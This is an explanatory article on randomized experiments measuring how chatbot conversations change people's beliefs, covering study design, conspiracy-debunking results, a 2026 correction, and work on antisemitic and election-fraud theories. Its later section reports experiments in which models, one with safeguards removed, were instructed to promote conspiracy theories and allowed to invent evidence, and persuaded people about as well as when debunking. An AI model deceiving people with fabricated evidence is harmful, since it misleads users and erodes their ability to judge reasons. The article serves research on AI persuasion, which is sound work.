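# Randomized experiments on belief change after conversations with AI

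## How these experiments measure a change of mind

In randomized experiments on AI and belief, researchers randomly assign people to different conversations with a chatbot and then compare their beliefs. The chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies to whatever a person types. Since 2024, researchers have run these experiments with tens of thousands of participants, many of them American and British adults from online survey platforms. The conversations have covered conspiracy theories, election candidates and public policy.

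Observing ordinary chatbot users cannot show whether a chatbot changed anyone's mind. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines and later trusts vaccines more may have been wavering already, or may have seen a doctor the same week. Experiments are designed to account for these other explanations, and most experiments on AI persuasion use a similar design.

### The standard design

Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, ran an early and much-copied experiment of this kind in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned about 60% of participants to discuss their theory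 with the model and the rest to discuss something else. For the conversation about the theory, they gave the model the person's reasons and rating and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person out of the belief. That conversation ran for three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Everyone then rated the same sentence again, and participants in the first of the two main studies were asked to rate it again 10 days and two months later.

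The same design works for political opinions with few changes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults to rate their agreement with three statements about one political issue on a 0–100 scale, let them talk with a model for two to ten turns, and then asked again. They defined the treatment effect as the treated group's average opinion after the conversation minus the control group's average.

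Random assignment lets researchers attribute that difference to the conversation. When chance decides who talks about what, the groups start out alike in age, politics, stubbornness and traits nobody measured, apart from what EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* calls random noise. Larger groups reduce this noise. The effect a study can measure also depends on what the researchers randomize. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which every participant talked with a persuasive model, and chance decided only who saw a warning first. Comparing those groups therefore gives the effect of the warning but can't give the effect of the conversation.

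Researchers use a control conversation, a chat with an AI on an unrelated subject, to account for changes that would have happened anyway. The conspiracy studies include only people who rate their theory at 50 or above. Some of those ratings are high partly by chance, because of a passing mood or a careless slider movement, and tend to fall when people are asked again. This effect, called regression to the mean, affects both groups equally, so subtracting the control group's change from the treatment group's removes it. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), belief in the conspiracy theories fell by only 1.4 points among control participants, who chatted about pets, firefighters or the American medical system.

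Talking to a chatbot may also change people's views regardless of what the conversation is about. This could have affected the results of *DeliberationBench* (2026), because half of its twelve topics concerned how people and chatbots should interact. Its control group talked with a chatbot about travel.

Some experiments have no control conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, omitted it because beliefs in earlier control groups had barely changed. They randomly assigned participants to a model arguing for a conspiracy theory or a model arguing against it, so the comparison between the two groups is still randomized. The shift reported for each group alone is a before-and-after change, which is not quite the same as a treatment effect.

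Asking the question before the conversation makes the results more precise, because researchers can adjust for where each person started, but people who remember their first answer may stick to it. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, found little or no distortion across six studies. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler later tested this on 13,163 American adults, in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, and found that asking the question beforehand made treatment effects consistently but only slightly smaller. They still recommend asking it in many cases. If anything, then, asking beforehand probably leads researchers to understate how far people moved.

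Researchers who try enough outcomes, subgroups and reasons for excluding people will find an effect by chance. To guard against this, a team can preregister its study by filing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan sets out the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and main analysis. In their 2024 studies, Costello and colleagues marked every analysis outside the plan "post hoc", and those results deserve less weight until someone repeats them. Teams do depart from their plans, and the filed version lets others see where. For *Just the Facts*, fewer people than expected described a real conspiracy belief, so Costello and colleagues changed their plan and recruited a second wave, using results from the first to decide its size.

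### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people rate their belief in a false claim at 70 on average, and researchers assign half of them to a persuasive conversation and half to a chat about pets. Afterwards, the treated group averages 58 and the control group 69, so the treatment effect is 69 − 58 = 11 points. The treated group fell by 12 points, but the control group's 1-point fall suggests that one of those points would have been lost without the persuasive conversation.

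Suppose also that the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average, is 25. The effect is then 11 / 25 = 0.44 SD. With 500 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about 8 to 14 points. Adjusting for the first ratings would usually narrow the interval.

Researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD) so that they can compare a study that uses a 0–100 scale with one that uses a seven-point scale. The result depends heavily on which standard deviation they divide by. In one treated group in *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it, because participants needed a first rating in the upper half of the scale to enter the study, but their second rating could fall anywhere. An 11-point effect is 0.71 SD when divided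 by the first figure and 0.45 SD when divided by the second. When two studies use the same scale, it is safer to compare their effects in points.

A month later the researchers ask again, and the gap between the groups is now 5 points. The retained share is 5 / 11, or 45%, but this estimate is very uncertain. If 400 people in each group answer the follow-up, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 8.5 points. That puts the retained share between 14% and 77%, even if the original 11-point gap were exact.

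*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) measures persistence another way, by estimating how much of each person's own initial change carried forward to the follow-up. This estimate is related to the retained share, but the two can differ. A study with no follow-up cannot measure persistence. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) acknowledges in its limitations section that immediate ratings cannot separate lasting revision from "transient compliance".

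These reports describe changes in belief in both points and percentages, which are easy to confuse. If someone starts at 70, a fall of 20 points takes them to 50, but a fall of 20% takes them to 56, because 20% of 70 is 14. Costello and colleagues used both measures in their first 2024 study, giving the treatment effect as 16.8 points and the fall within the treated group as 21%. A percentage point is one step on a belief scale from 0 to 100, but when the outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether someone would share a post, it is one person in every hundred.

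An average also doesn't show how the change was distributed among people. An average drop of 11 points could mean that everyone dropped by 11 points, or that 20 in every 100 people dropped by 55 points and the other 80 did not move. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found similar average shifts whether the model argued for or against the theory, but 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

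Where a person moves on the scale also matters. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) pointed out that going from 100 to 98 is a small concession by someone whose mind is made up, and asked how many people had crossed 50. Good reports give that count alongside the average.

### People who leave and people who play along

Attrition is the loss of participants before the final measurement. Excluding people before random assignment limits whom the results apply to, but the comparison between groups stays fair. Losing participants after assignment can bias that comparison, because the conversation may cause some of them to quit.

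In the invented example, suppose that 150 of the 500 treated people found the chatbot irritating, stayed at 70 and ignored the follow-up survey. The remaining 350 would average about 53, compared with 58 for all 500, so the measured effect would be about 5 points too large. If only 25 such people had left, the error would be about half a point.

Studies usually lose few participants during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The rates clearly differed in the second *Just the Facts* study, where 5.1% of people left the persuasive dialogue and 2.4% left the control group. Both teams reran their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original belief, and the results hardly changed. This assumption is cautious, but it would still overstate the chatbot's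 effect if some people left because the argument had made them more sure of their original belief.

Follow-ups lose far more people. In the first 2024 study, Costello and colleagues had lost nearly a third of their participants by the two-month survey. The rate was almost the same in both groups, and among treated participants, those who left had started with similar beliefs to those who stayed. That is reassuring, but the chatbot could still have changed the beliefs of those who left by a different amount.

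A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and change their answers to match. These experiments seem prone to this because a chatbot argues for eight minutes that a theory is false, and then the survey repeats its question about the theory, so participants can easily tell which answer the researchers want. A control chat about cats does not remove the problem, since it gives participants no similar hint about the hoped-for answer.

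Other survey research suggests that the distortion is usually small. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five published designs with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random subset of them the hypothesis. This did not change the treatment effects, and on average neither did paying people to confirm the hypothesis. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) shifted participants' beliefs about what the researchers wanted in 11 standard tasks and found bounds on the distortion averaging 0.13 SD. In the invented example, that would be about 3 of the 11 points. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), also concludes that the likely impact is limited.

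Mummolo and Peterson's explanation is partly that survey participants struggle to work out what a study is about, which is much less true of people who have just argued with a chatbot. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues ran a closer test by telling one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by about as much as it did without the announcement. The test could detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, so a large demand effect is unlikely but a modest one is possible. It is also harder to apply the results to daily life when participants know the AI is trying to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) noted that participants in the voter experiments knew this, which leaves it unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign.

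### What accuracy can mean

The experiments use the same 0–100 scale to measure very different things. A factual belief is about how the world is, and evidence can in principle show it to be right or wrong. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied such beliefs by having ChatGPT correct participants' economic misconceptions. A policy attitude is support for or opposition to a course of action, such as building more housing. A moral judgment is a view about what is right or wrong, such as the view that eating meat is wrong.

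Researchers can check directly whether a conversation moved people closer to the truth only when the belief is factual. Facts are relevant to opinions about housing policy or eating meat, but no fact-checker can mark a participant's final rating correct. In studies of attitudes, "accuracy" therefore refers to the claims the chatbot made during the conversation. Those claims can also be hard to classify. Another referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* asked whether the claim that Donald Trump managed the COVID response effectively is a factual statement or a subjective argument that cannot be fact-checked.

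### Persuasion, manipulation and autonomy

A treatment effect shows that a belief changed, but not whether the person had a fair chance to judge the reasons for changing it. Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs by assessing reasons for themselves. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion broadly, as any process of altering someone's belief, position or opinion. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their reasoning or exploiting their weaknesses. Philosophers dispute its exact boundaries, but some cases are clear. A chatbot that describes a real engineering report on why a building collapsed gives someone who believes it was sabotaged evidence to assess, whereas a chatbot that invents the report deceives that person, even if they reason carefully about it.

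The accuracy of a chatbot's claims bears directly on people's autonomy. The size and durability of a belief change are harder to interpret. A large effect means that whoever instructs the chatbot has more power over what people believe, but strong evidence should also produce large effects in people who are thinking well. If the change fades within a month, the person may have agreed out of politeness or forgotten the argument. If it lasts, they may have weighed and accepted the reasons, or they may still believe a falsehood that nobody corrected.

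## Talking conspiracy believers out of their theories

Psychologists have often treated belief in conspiracy theories as a prime example of resistance to evidence. According to influential accounts, people believe in secret plots because the belief meets a psychological need, such as a wish for control or certainty. If so, facts should do little to change their minds. Earlier interventions did have small effects. Costello and colleagues (2024) cite a meta-analysis of 273 results with an average effect of 0.16 SD, although much of that work did not focus on people who already believed the theory in question.

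Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier counterevidence had been too general. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and they can believe it for different reasons. A leaflet about the assassination of John F. Kennedy may never mention the detail that convinced a particular person, but a language model can respond to that detail once the person raises it.

### The 2024 experiments

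The two main studies involved American adults. GPT-4 Turbo responded to the evidence each person gave, often in hundreds of words, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The corrected data include 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second.

In the original analysis, which predates the 2026 correction, the treatment effect was 16.8 points in the first study (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) and 12.3 points in the second (10.1 to 14.7). In both studies, treated participants lost about 20% of their initial belief. In the first study, 27% of treated participants ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group.

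Participants in the first study had rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming one of their own, and the list may have influenced what they named, so Costello and colleagues removed it from the second study. They also disabled copying and pasting, so that participants couldn't easily have a chatbot write their answers. A supplementary study used a survey company whose respondents tend to pay less attention, and the effect there was 11 points.

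At the first study's two follow-ups, the researchers found no significant change from people's ratings right after the conversation. The estimated difference was 0.6 points at 10 days and 0.03 points at two months, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. When the researchers assumed that people missing from the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points. The effect was surprisingly durable for an eight-minute conversation, though later follow-ups on other theories have found more fading.

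The model reduced belief in nearly every common type of theory, including politically charged ones. The effect was 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19.

Committed believers also changed their minds on average, though probably by less than other people. Among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their view of the world, the effect was 5.8 points, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect for this group could be close to zero. Among the tenth of participants with the strongest general tendency to believe conspiracy theories, who endorsed almost all of the 15 well-known ones, the effect was 9.1 points (2.7 to 15.4). The effect was larger among people who trusted institutions and generative AI. All the participants took online surveys for money, and Costello and colleagues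 caution that people who attend conspiracy events or belong to conspiracy groups may be harder to persuade.

Belief in other theories fell too, even though the model had discussed only one with each person. Across the list of 15, average belief dropped by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Participants already doubted many of these theories, so their belief had little room to fall. Among the theories a person had believed beforehand, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 points in the control group. Regression to the mean probably explains much of the fall in the control group. The gap between the groups on these theories was still 5.3 points after two months. People who discover that the evidence for one theory is weak may examine others more closely, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

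In the second study, treated participants also became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join protests supporting the theory did not change significantly, but few had planned to protest in the first place. The researchers did not observe whether anyone acted on these intentions.

The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to rate the accuracy of all 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in a set of example conversations covering 11 common types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true (99.2%), one misleading and none false. This is a very good result, but the sample is small. Even if the claims had been chosen at random, finding no false ones would be compatible with about 2% of the model's claims being false.

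A model instructed to argue against a person's theory could also talk them out of a true one. About two dozen participants, or about 1%, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, a CIA programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the confidence interval ran from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. The effect differed significantly from that on people who named other theories. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo was less able to argue against true claims, or less likely to try, but the evidence is thin because the group was so small.

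### The 2026 correction

*Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. Journals use these notices to warn readers of possible problems while they investigate. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had learned that some published values were hard to reproduce from its public dataset. The team investigated and found that the published analysis code did not apply the screening rules described in the paper, and that a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. It gave *Science* the raw data and a corrected analysis, and reported that the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

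Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 29 September 2026 in an updated version of their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). After screening, 2,094 records remain across the two studies, and 2,044 of them include belief ratings from before and after the conversation. The original abstract reported 2,190 believers. In the revised abstract, the team keeps all the main findings, including the fall of about 20% in belief, its persistence after two months and the effect on entrenched believers. They now analyse protest intentions in only one of the second study's two survey waves.

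The number of screened records is about 4% below the original total. A change that small is unlikely to have much effect on an average difference of 12 to 17 points, although the team may have removed and added more records than the net figure shows. The team has released its analysis code and the inputs needed to rebuild the dataset, so other researchers can check the corrected results. As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether *Science* had published a formal correction or withdrawn its notice.

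Independent replications would be more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reported that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. He gave no sample sizes or effects, so it's hard to judge how closely their results matched the original ones. He also argued that journals should run full replications from researchers' data and code before accepting a paper, which could have caught these errors earlier.

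### Why the conversations worked

The 2024 conversations combined several things that might change someone's mind. The model presented facts, wrote fluently and at length, and tailored its replies to what each person believed. Participants may also have trusted it because it was an AI.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested which of these mattered by randomly assigning 1,297 people to eight versions of the experiment, using GPT-4. In one, they announced the AI's aim beforehand. In others, they asked participants to debate the AI, made its replies concise, or had it offer factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief still fell in all these versions. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using counterevidence.

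This is good evidence that the counterevidence was necessary. The version that failed still had a fluent AI trying to change participants' minds, so those features weren't enough on their own. The version in which the model simply offered information also suggests that the model did not need to push people towards a conclusion. With an average of about 160 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed differences of a few points between the versions that worked.

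Of the model's tactics, only those based on reasoning were significantly associated with belief change. This evidence is weaker than the result from randomly assigning the instruction to avoid counterevidence, because the model adapted its tactics to what each person wrote. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. The effect was larger among people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, meaning a willingness to consider evidence against their own views.

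Another experiment helps explain why it might be useful to answer each person's own evidence. In Rabb, Levontin and colleagues' *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, participants explained in their own words why they believed conspiracy theories about Jews. One of these was the Great Replacement theory, which the survey described as a Jewish plot to change the make-up of the US population and tip elections. Of the claims made in support of it, 60% were each made by only one participant. A fixed text that answered them all would have to cover dozens of arguments, most of them irrelevant to any one reader.

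People can respond to evidence this way without being able to tell whether it is sound. Costello and colleagues later found that models told to promote conspiracy theories could also persuade people.

### Whether people need to know it is an AI

Many people see a chatbot as more neutral than a human opponent, and admitting a mistake to a machine may be less embarrassing. If the effect found in 2024 depended on these reactions to a chatbot, a human expert presenting the same facts would be less persuasive.

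Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that they were talking to an AI or an "expert", and also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

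Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Belief fell by 10 points among people who had named a conspiracy theory and by 5 points among the others. These are before-and-after changes, because the experiment had no control group.

Among participants told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Attrition was very high, at 47.5% with the expert label and 42.7% with the AI label. Boissin and colleagues still found no effect of the label when they assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief, or when they excluded the people who had suspected an AI.

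*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment by a separate team, reached a different conclusion. It studied 554 American and British adults who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. The team recruited people with negative views of the vaccine, reasoning that health beliefs matter more to people's lives than theories about decades-old events such as the Kennedy assassination, the most common topic in the 2024 experiments. Participants talked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds, and control participants discussed the fire department.

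When participants knew they were talking to an AI, belief fell by 7.9 points more than in the control group (5.4 to 10.4). About 12% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group. The effect is smaller than in the 2024 studies, but an independent team produced the same kind of change with another company's model and a topic that people still argue about.

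Ballot and colleagues told a third group that they were talking to a student, journalist or trainee social worker. To make this believable, they added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours. Belief in this group fell by 13.8 points more than in the control group, nearly twice the effect with the AI label. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

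This difference between the labels may be partly an artefact of the exclusions. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in the human-label group, but excluded nobody from the AI group for a similar reason. People who see through a false story may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 people had not changed their minds at all, including them would cut the human-label effect from 13.8 points to about 9, close to the 7.9 points for the AI label. The researchers found no difference in initial belief, age or education between the people they excluded and those they kept, but they did not measure gullibility.

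In both experiments the model persuaded people under either label, so people do not need to know that it is an AI to be persuaded. However, when DiGiuseppe and Robison led participants to see a model as politically biased, it persuaded them less, and they became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. A health topic might raise similar suspicions. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people may have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment.

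### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked on most of the studies that extended their result to other beliefs, including the antisemitism experiment by Rabb and colleagues. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the report on this experiment. The participants were 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. These theories might be especially hard to correct because they have a long history and often accompany prejudice.

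Rabb and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the main condition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the participant's theory. In the control condition, participants discussed working from home. In the third, participants also discussed working from home, then read a message stating that an AI had judged their belief to be a dangerous conspiracy theory. The message gave no evidence against the belief.

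Belief fell 13.1 points more after the debunking conversation than after the control conversation (10.5 to 15.7), similar to the 2024 results. It fell 9.3 points more after the debunking conversation than after the warning message (6.4 to 12.1), so the warning alone lowered belief by about 4 points more than the control conversation did.

The warning condition helps test for demand effects because it also makes the hoped-for answer obvious but offers no evidence. Most of the 13-point effect did not appear in this group, and Rabb and colleagues conclude that demand effects cannot explain their result. They are probably right about most of the effect, but arguing with a chatbot for several rounds may put more pressure on people than reading one message, so the comparison may not fully rule out demand effects.

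The conversation was somewhat less effective for participants with the strongest antisemitic beliefs. It did not significantly improve participants' overall view of Jews. But among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group (3.5 to 11.2). Most of the others already viewed Jews favourably and had less room to improve.

Of the 1,224 participants, 896 returned about five weeks later. Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the initial change in belief remained. Average belief in the debunking group fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, and was 70.3 at the follow-up. This means 80% of the group's initial drop remained, but that figure is not adjusted for a decline in the control group over the same period. Among people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews, favourability no longer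 differed significantly between the groups at follow-up, although the smaller sample made a lasting effect harder to detect.

### Beliefs about election fraud

The model had much smaller effects on beliefs about the 2020 election. Before the 2024 presidential election, a team that again included Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran two experiments with Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. *Dialogues on Democracy* reports the experiments, and the detailed results appear in Hopkins, Costello and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*.

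In the first experiment, Hopkins and colleagues asked 1,170 participants how likely it was that fraud had changed the outcome of the 2020 election. They compared a model that responded to the person's own reasons with one instructed to disagree without using counterevidence or reasoning. There was no control conversation on an unrelated subject. In the preregistered analysis, belief ended 2.5 points lower with the model that responded to people's reasons than with the one that plainly disagreed. A third version, which also tailored its arguments to the person's values, lowered belief by 2 points compared with plain disagreement, but that difference was not statistically significant.

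The second experiment had 598 participants and included a control conversation about cats and dogs. Compared with the control group, belief that fraud had changed the outcome fell by 2.8 points after the tailored conversation and by 3.3 points after plain disagreement. The margin of error on each figure was about 2.5 points, so the experiment does not show that either approach worked better than the other on this question.

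The results differed on a second measure, participants' confidence in a summary of their own claims about the election. Confidence fell by 3.1 points after the tailored conversation and did not change after plain disagreement. A clear statement of disagreement may be enough to shift someone's answer to a general question, while people may need evidence before they reconsider the specific claims behind it. Because the effects are so small, the pattern could also be partly due to chance. Either way, the results complicate the conclusion from *Just the Facts* that persuasion without counterevidence does nothing.

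Uneven dropout could also have exaggerated the advantage of the tailored arguments. In the chat version of the first experiment, 15% of people in the tailored conversation left, compared with 7% of those who faced plain disagreement.

It isn't clear why these effects were so much smaller than the 10.6 points for election-fraud theories in the 2024 experiments. The participants came from the survey company with less attentive respondents, but the supplementary 2024 study used the same company and found an effect of 11 points. Politics may be a better explanation, since all the participants were Republicans, 87% had voted for Donald Trump in 2020, and another election with Trump on the ballot was approaching. In the 2024 experiments, people with any political views could choose election fraud as their theory.

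A University of Maryland thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, also found that most participants' views barely changed. The model sometimes made unsupported claims or drifted from its instructions, which made it harder to give every participant the same treatment. The thesis concludes that short factual rebuttals rarely shift beliefs that rest on distrust or partisan identity. The larger experiments found average changes of 2 or 3 points, which could occur even if most people hardly changed their views.

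### Theories about recent events

Conspiracy theories often spread within hours of a shocking event, before investigators have established what happened. A language model has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it, so it may have less evidence to offer about these theories than about older ones.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Participants with conspiratorial views of the attack talked with a model for five turns. The conversation reduced belief by 0.38 SD, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 SD in the two main 2024 studies. Follow-up results for these newer theories were weak or null. An early conversation may therefore reduce belief while a theory is spreading, but the effect may not last two months,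 as it did in the 2024 experiments, when the event is still in the news.

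## When the AI argues for the conspiracy theory

In the debunking experiments, the model usually argued for the accurate position and persuaded people mainly through the evidence it offered. But a model can also produce evidence for a false position, inventing it if necessary. The effect of persuasive AI therefore depends on whether there is a truth advantage, meaning that true positions persuade more than false ones when argued with equal effort. If the advantage is large, persuasive AI should push people towards accurate beliefs on balance, but if there is none, the direction depends on whoever instructs the model.

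Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) first reported three experiments on this question, with 2,724 Americans, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In July 2026 they released a new version, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which added a fourth experiment and brought the total to 3,996 participants. They also corrected the January abstract's claim that all three original experiments were preregistered. They had not filed a separate plan for the third and now label its results exploratory.

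### How far belief moved in each direction

Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it. The researchers kept only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75 on the 0–100 scale, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

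The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, which the researchers had removed so that the model would not refuse harmful requests. The second used the standard GPT-4o, and the third added an instruction to argue only with accurate information. In the fourth, each participant talked with one of four newer models. In every experiment except the third, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence for whichever side it was arguing.

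The table gives the average change in belief in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed (1,092 people) | +13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | −12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) |
| GPT-4o, standard (814 people) | +11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | −12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate (818 people) | +4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | −11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) |
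| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | −17.1 (12.8 to 21.4) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | −25.3 (19.4 to 31.1) |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | −18.5 (14.1 to 22.9) |

The fourth experiment had 1,272 participants, some of whom talked with GPT-5.2, a model that mostly would not promote the theories.

When the models were allowed to lie, they were not consistently better at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them. GPT-4o shifted people's beliefs by about the same amount in either direction, with or without its safeguards. Claude was somewhat better at promoting the theories, and Gemini was somewhat better at debunking them. The newer models produced larger shifts than GPT-4o, perhaps because they wrote about twice as much per conversation as the standard version of GPT-4o, but they were also tested on a separately recruited group of people.

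Without a control conversation, it is harder to be sure that the shifts in the two directions were equal. Splitting the first experiment's total gap of about 26 points into a rise of 13.6 and a fall of 12.1 assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. If it would have fallen by 1 point anyway, the promoting effect is 1 point larger and the debunking effect 1 point smaller, so the estimated difference between them is off by 2 points. Judging by earlier control groups, this error is probably small.

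People differed a lot in how much their beliefs changed. Those who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views made no reliable difference.

### Why it matters that people were uncertain

The researchers recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, which let them assign similar people to hear it debunked or promoted. Believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides the belief. If the researchers had debunked theories with believers and promoted them to sceptics, any difference in the results could have come from the people rather than from the truth of the arguments. Participants who started near the middle of the scale also had room to move either way.

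These results are hard to compare with those for committed believers. The 12-point falls here look similar to the effects of 12.3 and 16.8 points in the 2024 debunking studies, but participants in those studies all started in the upper half of the scale. A 12-point fall can reverse a weak leaning, as from 55 to 43, or leave someone still believing the theory, as from 85 to 73. The new experiments also don't show whether a model could persuade someone who firmly rejects a theory, because nobody like that took part.

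Uncertain people may also be the least able to tell good arguments from bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about physics, probability and logic, then had a model argue for an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant. Among people who had been 50% confident in their answer, the model was only about 1 percentage point more likely to persuade them when it argued for the truth. Among people who had been 90% confident, the advantage was about 17 percentage points. Most of this advantage arose because people with right answers became much harder to persuade as their confidence rose, while confidence made less difference among people with wrong answers.

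On the scale Jones and colleagues used, 0% confidence means being completely unsure, so a rating of 75 for a conspiracy theory, halfway between unsure and certain, is roughly 50% confidence. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments rated their theory between 25 and 75, which puts them all at or below about 50% confidence, where Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage. That analysis was exploratory and its questions were very different from conspiracy theories, but it suggests that Costello and colleagues recruited the people among whom a truth advantage was least likely to appear.

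A quiz experiment also gives some support to a truth advantage. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. By comparison, accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher when Claude argued for the right answer and 15.1 points lower when it argued for a wrong one.

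Deception looks more powerful by those figures, but it also had more answers to change, since only about 30% would have been wrong without Claude. Claude corrected a net 41% of those and spoiled a net 22% of the answers that would have been right. People also became more resistant to Claude's false arguments as the quiz went on, while their response to its true ones did not change significantly. A single conversation about a conspiracy theory gives people little chance to develop this resistance.

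### How people judged the model that misled them

Participants rated the misleading model higher than the debunking model. In the first experiment, they scored it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.1 for the debunking model. They also rated its arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative, but saw the two models as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversation and by 0.37 after the debunking one.

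The difference in trust is small, the researchers had not preregistered the comparison, and with the standard GPT-4o the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Costello and colleagues also write that a pooled analysis of all four experiments showed higher ratings for the debunking model. This contradicts their abstract and discussion, so it may be a slip.

These ratings are still worrying, because people who noticed they were being deceived would probably have rated the model lower. But the ratings may not mean that people prefer falsehoods. Everyone had picked a theory they found partly credible, so the promoting model encouraged a suspicion they already had, while the debunking model challenged it. A model that encouraged a true suspicion might have been just as popular. An agreeable manner may also raise ratings. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools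 help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was wrong.

### Large changes and social media posts
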